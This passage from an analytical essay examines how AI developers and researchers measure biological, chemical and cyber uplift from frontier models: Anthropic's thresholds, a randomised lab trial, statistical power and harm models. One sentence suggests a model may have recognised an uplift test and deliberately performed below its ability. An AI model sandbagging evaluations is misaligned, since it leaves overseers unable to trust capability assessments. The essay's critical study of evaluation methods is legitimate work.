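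All the models in Anthropic's comparison had exceeded this threshold, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 exceeded it too. Anthropic released both Sonnet models with the lighter safeguards, without ASL-3 protections, but gave Opus 4 those protections after a trial in which it stayed below the acceptable limit.

This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Anthropic used most of its tests to rule out danger. A model that does badly on virology questions is unlikely to help a novice make a virus, but a high score doesn't settle whether a model could. Ho and Berg describe such tests similarly and call a high score highly ambiguous evidence. Once every new model scores above the threshold, the test can no longer rule out danger, and the developer has to rely on other tests.

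Anthropic described the test as saturated, which usually means that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3, and they considered it implausible that errors in the questions would prevent models from scoring higher. The test could still show which models were better at virology, although it could no longer show whether a model met Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic kept using the test, and a June 2026 changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still refers to it.

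### The thresholds CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic later ran separate trials with experts and reported uplifts of 1.82× and 1.97×, both below the 2× level it treated as a signal. Those trials could not have distinguished 1.97× from 2× unless they were many times larger than the 2025 trial.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy. *Section 2*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the change as a move from yes-or-no capability thresholds towards overall risk assessments. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, and a system card for each new model.

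Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons remain. CB-1 concerns known weapons and is worded much like the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, explains that to reach CB-2, a model would have to work at the level of a world-leading expert or a top research team.

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It ran two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. In the second, no participant wrote a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

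Looking for a single dangerous plan is better than comparing average scores, because an average doesn't show whether any one plan is dangerous. This test also doesn't depend on a ratio to a control group. But the graders have to decide what counts as "highly uplifted" and "credible", and another panel might decide differently. Finding no such plan is also less reassuring when there are fewer participants, because a small group may not include anyone who could have written one.

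Anthropic then changed CB-2 itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. In September, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could functionally replace rare expert talent and concluded, "with some uncertainty", that they could not. The April and September conclusions that a model is "below CB-2" therefore don't necessarily mean the same thing, though a company may have good reasons to reword a threshold, such as a term that evaluators found impossible to apply.

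CB-1 no longer distinguishes between leading Claude models. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. A company that assumes its new models have a capability no longer needs an uplift trial to decide whether to apply safeguards. The important measurements then concern the safeguards, including whether they are switched on.

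According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". It did so because its bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. Constantin also reports that Anthropic revised its February verdict. The models' abilities had not changed, so an uplift ratio from a trial with the safeguards removed could not have detected the increase in estimated risk.

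### The assessment of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, released under different conditions. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a trial in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks. In a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in a scenario on rare earths. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus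 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

These figures suggest very different levels of risk. If the participants used the full 16 hours, or about two working days, for work estimated to take 15 days without the model, Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast. That sounds far more alarming than 2.53×, while a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 sounds reassuring. The 5× limit from 2025 isn't a basis for choosing between them because it applied to novices' scores, not experts' time. The 15-day estimate also depends on graders imagining how the work would have gone without the model, whereas the 2025 trial had a control group that attempted the task.

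The review agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. According to the review, Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". The review also warns that each model is a modest improvement on the last, so this method might not detect in advance the one that makes the difference. Anthropic raised the same concern in 2025, warning that comparing each model with its predecessor on a biology test could have a "frog-boiling effect".

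### Judgement and fixed numbers

The history of the 2.8× limit gives good reasons for using judgement. The limit depended on the control group and the rubric, both of which could change, and it came with an upper limit that no model could reach. Under a strict reading of the result, Opus 4 would have received the lighter safeguards, even though experts had found increased risk. Anthropic looked at all the evidence and chose the safer option. Ho and Berg did not find strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's choice was largely justified because the tests left too much uncertainty to rule out the possibility.

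However, Anthropic did not have to rely so heavily on judgement. Its 2025 limit didn't specify whether the best estimate or the top of the uncertainty range had to be below 2.8×. If it had, the number would probably have led to the same decisions, and outsiders could have checked them.

Outside checks are valuable because a developer has a commercial interest in the outcome. Ho and Berg argue that companies have an incentive to test too little or to under-report dangerous capabilities, since a bad result brings delays and restrictions. In 2025 Anthropic made a judgement that went against that incentive, but it and other companies may not always do so. An overall judgement by a company's own staff is also much harder to dispute than a number.

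Outsiders have had little to check in the more recent assessments. The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from subjective ratings by small groups of experts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported outside testing of autonomy risks by the evaluation group METR, but disclosed no comparable testing of chemical and biological risks.

A developer could still use its own judgement while making that judgement easier to check. Before a trial, it could publish the score, feasibility rating or time saving that would count as crossing the threshold, along with the grading rules and how it will treat uncertainty. It could share any details that might help an attacker only with an outside panel. If the developer then departed from the published rule, as Anthropic in effect did with Opus 4, it would have to explain why, which would be much harder if the decision removed safeguards than if it added them.

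## A randomised laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

Anthropic's trials graded written plans, so they could not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave about half of 153 novices access to AI models and found no significant difference between the groups in how many completed the main tasks. A developer would need stronger evidence than this trial produced to claim that its model does not increase the risk.

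### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. In summer 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks separate, so nobody practised the whole process.

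Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The network blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Both groups had a full laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not switch to a more striking one after seeing the data.

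That outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have given that group the higher rate.

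The other results lean towards a benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the groups. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them.

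The researchers also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that treats the effects on different tasks as related. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than one planned beforehand, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who completed the core tasks.

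### Why "no significant difference" is not "no increase"

A significance test measures how surprising a trial's results would be if the model made no difference. Unsurprising results can mean that the model has no effect or that the trial had too few participants to detect one. Suppose a developer tests five people with its model and five without, and the model raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%. The developer would still find no significant difference about 85% of the time. If regulators treated that finding as a pass, developers could pass most easily by running tiny trials.

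Active Site's trial was large by the standards of the field, but its designers had expected many more people to succeed, assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that forecasters also overestimated success. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists in the survey were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

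With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The number of people needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ depends on the size of the rise and on chance variation in each group. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number per group is

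n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 435, or 870 people in all. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors put its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate 870 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the cost per person would probably fall in a larger trial.

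### Naming the largest acceptable increase

Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and they approve the cheaper drug only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. For an AI model, the margin would be the largest acceptable increase in novices' success. A small trial gives a wide interval and usually fails the test, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people.

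In Active Site's trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than without. A standard method (Newcombe's) gives a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The models would have passed with a margin of 10 points and failed with a margin of 5. But the researchers designed the trial to look for an improvement and did not set a margin, so anyone who sets one now can choose whether the models pass.

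The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of passing, if 5% of the control group succeed.

| Margin | Per group, if the model has no effect | Per group, if the model adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75 | 100 |
| 5 points | 300 | 510 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 8,200 |
| 1 point | 7,500 | No trial is large enough |

The pooled analysis suggests that the models of 2025 help a little. Such a model is much harder to clear than one that doesn't help at all, and its developer would need either a generous margin or thousands of volunteers.

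### Where the margin has to come from

The margin depends on how much harm an extra success would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year try to make a weapon and each success kills 100. Each percentage point added to their chance of success would cause 20 expected deaths a year. If society would accept no more than one extra death a year, the margin would have to be 0.05 points, and the trial would need about three million people in each group.

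That example assumes that anyone who can do the laboratory work will also manage the rest of the attack. If only one in a hundred of them would, the same limit of one death would give a margin of 5 points, and 300 people per group would be enough. The required group size falls by a factor of 10,000 even though the model and the laboratory tasks are the same.

A laboratory trial can't measure the number of attempts, the deaths per success or the chance of getting past the remaining obstacles. People have to estimate these and decide how many added deaths are acceptable. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues made one such judgement when they linked a fivefold rise in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of a large outbreak.

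### Laboratory success and written scores

The upper end of both intervals, 2.62, is below Anthropic's 2.8× limit, but this does not show that the models of 2025 met it. Anthropic applied the limit to average scores on written plans, while Hong and colleagues measured how many people succeeded at physical tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

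The two kinds of study can produce very different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment in which 57 novices worked on biology tasks at a computer. They were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them, and the models included several used in Active Site's trial. A developer could therefore report more than a fourfold uplift or no significant uplift for roughly the same generation of models, depending on whether it ran a computer-based test or a laboratory trial.

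The estimate of 1.42× also applies to a single task. The same statistical model gives only 1.32× for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the single-task ratio can't simply be multiplied across tasks. Doing so for three tasks would give about 2.9×, just above Anthropic's limit. A limit on uplift has to state whether it covers one step or the whole project.

The best-known early studies, from 2024, were written exercises. OpenAI gave research tasks about biological threats to 100 people, with 25 in each condition, and RAND, a research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues give uplift ratios of 1.15 for OpenAI's study and 0.94 for RAND's, neither significantly different from 1. RAND had four to six teams in each condition, so it had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. Both studies were useful first attempts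 to compare results with a control group, but as evidence that a model adds no risk, they have the same weakness as Active Site's trial, in a more severe form.

### How the trial differs from an attack

Even a much larger trial of this kind would not measure an attacker's chance of success. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to join the steps into one process. Both groups' success rates are therefore probably much higher than they would be for a complete project. The measured uplift could be too high or too low, because models might help a great deal or hardly at all with the parts the trial left out.

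The participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, but none was trying to hurt anyone. A committed attacker might persist longer and work harder to learn what a model can do. In the group with models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial probably understates the uplift for someone who uses models skilfully, but participants who used models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so persistence alone may add little.

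The trial also limited participants to 156 hours and did not let them study at home. The group with models was further along on almost every step, so more of its members might have finished in a longer trial. But the control group might also have caught up, in which case the models would have saved time without changing who eventually succeeds. Saving time would be a much smaller contribution for an attacker with a year to spare.

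Two features of the design raise the estimated uplift. The models had no safety classifiers, so they were less likely to refuse requests than a public service would be. The control group had no AI, whereas a real novice without access to one company's new model can use another's. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of three companies' models, which is probably larger than the marginal risk from any one of them.

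The most important difference is now the age of the models. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to the METR post. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out where the models had failed. They looked at a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right components and method for one of the core tasks. Many people in the group with models had requested wrong components along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted 56 people in that group as having requested the correct components. Only 12 of them completed the task, and this 21% success rate made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have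 been as high as 41%.

The mid-2025 models often gave bad advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that newer trials could find more uplift. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The transcript analysis is a good reason to think those figures are too low, though nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer models by December 2026.

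### A standard experiment

Vaccaro and colleagues proposed a common design for uplift experiments in January 2026, with three conditions: people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. In the component-choosing step of Active Site's trial, an AI-only condition would have shown whether the models couldn't give the right answer or the participants didn't know how to ask for it.

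Researchers would register their plans in advance, using a secure service run by government AI safety institutes if the details are dangerous. They would recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. When they find no significant difference, they would run an equivalence test, which adds a lower limit to the upper limit used in a non-inferiority test. These rules would prevent most of the misreadings described above, but they still depend on the effect size researchers choose. If the smallest effect that matters is a rise from 5% to 25%, about 80 people per group are enough, roughly the size of Active Site's trial, but a trial that size could miss a doubling from 5% to 10%.

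The proposal is less convincing on stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one, which nobody can ethically measure. They suggest testing the prediction on other tasks that are similar and safe, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from the most dangerous task they may test to the real one. Their standard for a good prediction is also unclear. The main text's example is a stand-in that explains at least 25% of the variation in other tasks, while the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which would explain only about 6%.

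A full trial for every new model would be too slow, so the proposal is to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimate crosses a threshold. Researchers would need many past trials to fit the formula for these estimates, but the proposal's own review lists nine experiments, only one of which has public data.

Another way to save effort is to keep one task fixed and change only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a piece of AI training software, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The task was unrelated to weapons, but a laboratory trial could use the same design, though it would need a control group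 without AI.

The METR post suggests running laboratory trials about every six months and relying on cheaper tests in between. Some models would then be on the market for months before anyone tested them properly, which the post considers tolerable only if the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company that publishes its model's weights can't do that. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, covers an open-weight model. The company ran a written-plan trial with 20 people, using another open model as the baseline, and found no statistically significant difference. It concluded that neither model offers material uplift. A trial of that size could miss a large effect, and a comparison between two models can't show whether either helps more than a search engine. Reflection AI's own laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

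## Converting test scores into expected harm

Some researchers have tried to combine test scores with estimates of quantities that laboratory trials don't measure, such as the number of attacks and the harm from each one. They have made the most progress on cyberattacks, which happen often enough for police and security companies to have some data on them.

### Six steps from a score to a yearly loss

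Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method they had developed at the research organisation SaferAI. In the same month, December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, which can give hundreds of combinations, and keep a few that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. The nine in the cyber study range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to espionage by a state.
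2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each stage, such as entering a network and copying its files.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI, from incident reports, surveys and case studies.
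4. Choose tests whose scores indicate how much a model could help. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could reliably do a particular task from one of these tests, and everything easier.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range one expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

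The most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals copy a victim's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The baseline is the expected-harm formula with the number of attempts split in two:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

All four inputs are indirect estimates. For example, one security firm put the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes at about $550,000, while another put it at $2.73 million. As a check, the researchers calculated that their figures implied each criminal group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered plausible.

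Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists whom the researchers approached then estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. For each of ten quantities, at five levels of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers online and then made a second round of estimates.

This took too much of the specialists' time to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

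### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than at the baseline. Expected losses from invoice fraud by amateurs rose the most, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Losses were higher still with a hypothetical model that could do every task in both tests. In some scenarios AI mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

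Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues found that the fall was partly an artefact of how the simulated experts revised the baseline ranges. They often replaced lopsided ranges, which included a small chance of very large losses, with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Removing the largest possible losses lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

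The ransomware scenario is the only one that both humans and the AI model assessed. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, these differences compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times the model's. The other eight results may therefore be far too low, or the humans may have been too pessimistic. No outcome data exist to show whose estimates were closer.

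Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and suggest using them to compare risks and choose which defences to improve first. Even comparisons between scenarios need care, because eight of the nine depend on one AI model's answers. That model's Cybench score also defined the state of the art, so the model was in effect estimating how useful it would be to criminals.

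The tests may not stay useful for long. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, so it could hardly distinguish a new model from its predecessor. Analysts would have to choose a harder test and ask the experts again.

### A worldwide total for one model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a simpler calculation to work out how far a company would have to restrict access to a dangerous model. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so nearly all of the $500 billion is an estimate of harm that no single agency has recorded.

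They divided this total among ten types of attack. For each type, they chose figures for how many extra attempts would follow if the public had access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and how often those attempts would succeed. The added harm is

baseline attempts × share of extra attempts × their chance of success × harm per success

For password theft by phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year at the baseline, 20% more attempts with the model, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of harm per success. That gives $19.2 billion of added harm a year. The table groups all ten types.

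| Type of attack | Baseline harm a year | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords, simple malicious software | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including on infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
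| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

They then multiplied the added harm by a factor for each way of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
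| Vetted users only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| The company's staff only | Close to zero | Less than $0.01 billion |

The range within each row reflects the type of attacker. A state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than an amateur can, so vetting keeps out fewer of the most sophisticated attackers.

The limit is $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's law on frontier AI. Expected harm under public access is $67.9 billion a year, so the company would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its public-access level to stay within the limit. On these figures, restricting the model to vetted users is enough, but adding safety filters is not.

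The 1.5% is a useful kind of objective because an auditor could try to measure whether a company meets it. The audit would have to cover how often false identities pass the vetting, how often jailbreaks work, how many accounts criminals take over, and how well the company protects the model's weights. Anterola and colleagues present the figure as a target for such audits and don't claim any existing scheme achieves it.

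### How little the total depends on the test

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses so that the ten types of attack would add up to $500 billion. The breakdown is therefore not independent evidence that phishing does more damage than, say, attacks on infrastructure. They also acknowledge that the release factors are their own assumptions, without a source. If the factors for vetted users were a little over three times too low, that option would exceed $1 billion as well.

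The estimate also leaves out the AI model's benefit to defenders, although the same abilities can help a company find and repair its weaknesses. As a check, the researchers cancelled part of the added harm from the four simplest types of attack, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Cancelling half of it reduces the total added harm to $43.1 billion, and cancelling all of it reduces the total to $18.25 billion. Defenders could also use AI to prevent attacks that would have happened anyway. If they prevented 14% of the existing $500 billion in harm, the net increase would be about zero.

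Other assumptions make the total too low. The calculation counts only the extra attempts, so it assumes that criminals who are already active gain nothing from the model. If their success rates rose to match the newcomers' wherever the newcomers' are higher, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. The number of extra attempts could also be much larger if AI systems launched attacks on their own.

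The $1 billion limit in the Californian law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. The $500 billion also includes what people spend to defend themselves, which is a cost of cybercrime but not damage from any particular attack. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

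They are confident of one conclusion, that public access would exceed the limit, because even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm would be $13.6 billion. But this check varies only the baseline and keeps the assumed percentages of extra attempts. A simpler reason for the result is that the $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. Any model that raised cybercrime by more than that would exceed the limit, while one that lowered it slightly would pass. Nobody could observe such a small change, because the total is uncertain by a factor of ten.

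The test result has little influence on the total. It is used only to set the chance of success against large companies, and it comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs.

| Complete attacks in ten runs | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|
| 0 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 (Claude Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

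A model that never completed the simulated attack would still be about 50 times over the limit. Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from assumptions about phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, which the simulation doesn't test.

The researchers also estimated the chance of success against large companies by multiplying figures for each stage of an attack, taken mostly from the ransomware scenario in the SaferAI study. This gave 8.4% instead of 60%, and they do not explain the sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, which again shows how little the total depends on the model's measured ability.

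### A trigger that a single success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company should have to strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the 32-step attack at all. They argue that no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first success marked a real change in ability. They don't use the harm calculation to justify this threshold, which is sensible because by their own figures a model with no complete runs would also need restrictions.

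They worried that the verdict might depend on one lucky run. Their rule therefore uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate, calculated by a standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson), and applies only if that lower end is above zero. But this adds no protection. With one success in n runs, the lower end of a 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

For one success in ten runs, this is about 0.25%. It approaches zero as the number of runs grows but never reaches it, because a model with a true rate of zero could not have succeeded. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success".

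A single success proves that the model can complete the attack, unless the simulation or its scoring went wrong. But a company's chance of seeing one depends heavily on how many times it runs the test.

| True completion rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A company could try to avoid the trigger by running the test as few times as possible, so the rule has to fix the number of runs in advance, as the proposal requires. Even then, ten runs are too few to be reassuring, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all ten. The paper lists several models with no successes in ten runs as having a completion rate below 5%, but supporting that with 95% confidence would take 59 runs without a success.

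Guarding against a lucky run requires a threshold above zero for the lower end of the confidence interval. If the threshold were 5%, for example, a model would need at least three successes in ten. Mythos Preview would qualify, but GPT-5.5, with two, would not. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a threshold because somebody would have to defend the number chosen, whereas the difference between no successes and some is hard to dispute. A false alarm also does fairly little harm when the rule only triggers extra safeguards. They could drop the confidence interval and defend the simpler rule on those grounds.

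The rule also has to set how much computation the model may use. Models got further through the simulated attack when they could process more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and their progress showed no sign of levelling off at the proposed limit of 100 million. A model that fails every run at that limit might succeed for a criminal willing to pay for more tokens.

### Why the same method gave no biological threshold

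Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same approach to biological weapons and concluded that they could not set a threshold. In cybercrime, analysts can compare their estimates with crime surveys, company losses and tests on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that analysts have to rely on judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths. They could not tell from past attacks if these estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

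A test that measures the whole process could substitute for the missing record. The researchers wanted one that covers every stage, that several organisations have validated, and that the best models haven't already mastered. They found tests that met some of these criteria but none that met all of them. The Virology Capabilities Test is widely used, and leading models score only about 52% on it, but it covers a single stage. Anthropic's expert uplift trials come closest to covering the full process, but nobody outside the company can repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials had so few participants that this could easily be chance, or the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

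One way to analyze a biological attack is to divide it into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the organism, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. If every stage has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. If an AI model raises the chance at one stage from p to p′ and changes nothing else, it multiplies the overall chance by p′/p. Since p′ can't be more than 1, that factor is at most 1/p.

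A common reassuring argument rests on this limit. Models help most with planning, where they mainly supply information, and much less with physical work. If an attacker already has a 50% chance of getting the plan right, even perfect advice can at most double the overall chance of success. The table shows this for a hypothetical four-stage attack.

| Case | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Planning 50%, materials 10%, production 5%, delivery 20% | 1 in 2,000 |
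| Planning always succeeds | 1 in 1,000 |
| Production always succeeds | 1 in 100 |
| Every stage is 1.5 times as likely to succeed | About 1 in 400 |
| As in the first row, but with three independent ways to get materials, each with a 10% chance | About 1 in 740 |

A moderate improvement at every stage has a larger effect than perfect planning alone, because the gains multiply. The 1/p limit also holds only if the other stages stay the same, but a better plan could make later stages easier.

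Alternative routes weaken the reassurance further. If an attacker can get materials in any of several ways, the chance of succeeding at that stage is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. An analyst who modelled only one route would underestimate the overall risk by a factor of 2.7. The routes may not be independent, since someone who lacks the skill for one could fail at all of them for the same reason. The true figure would then lie between 10% and 27%. Anterola and colleagues think that both acquisition and delivery have alternative routes, but they acknowledge that experts disagree about how many.

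The difficult stages may also become easier. Some AI systems plan gene-editing experiments for non-specialists, and others assist laboratory work in real time through smart glasses and robots. None of this work shows that AI can take someone through a complete attack, but it suggests that an argument based on the difficulty of physical work needs regular checking.

They describe what a threshold might look like but don't set a working one. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if at least a tenth of the simulated results showed more than, say, a doubling of the overall chance, and if the improvement was concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery. They add the second condition because they believe that gains in planning don't change the overall chance. Their own formula contradicts this. In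 the invented example, perfect planning doubles the overall chance, however difficult the other stages are. The second condition could therefore exclude a model that had doubled the risk.

Others have estimated the risk of an epidemic directly from a hypothetical trial result. Murray and colleagues describe work by Halstead and Righetti, who supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimated how much more likely a lone attacker would be to start an epidemic. The forecasters in the survey about Active Site's trial made a similar judgement. A developer could use such an estimate to choose a margin for a laboratory trial, but it is as hard to check as those that Anterola and colleagues declined to turn into a threshold.

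### Objections to numbers built on expert judgement

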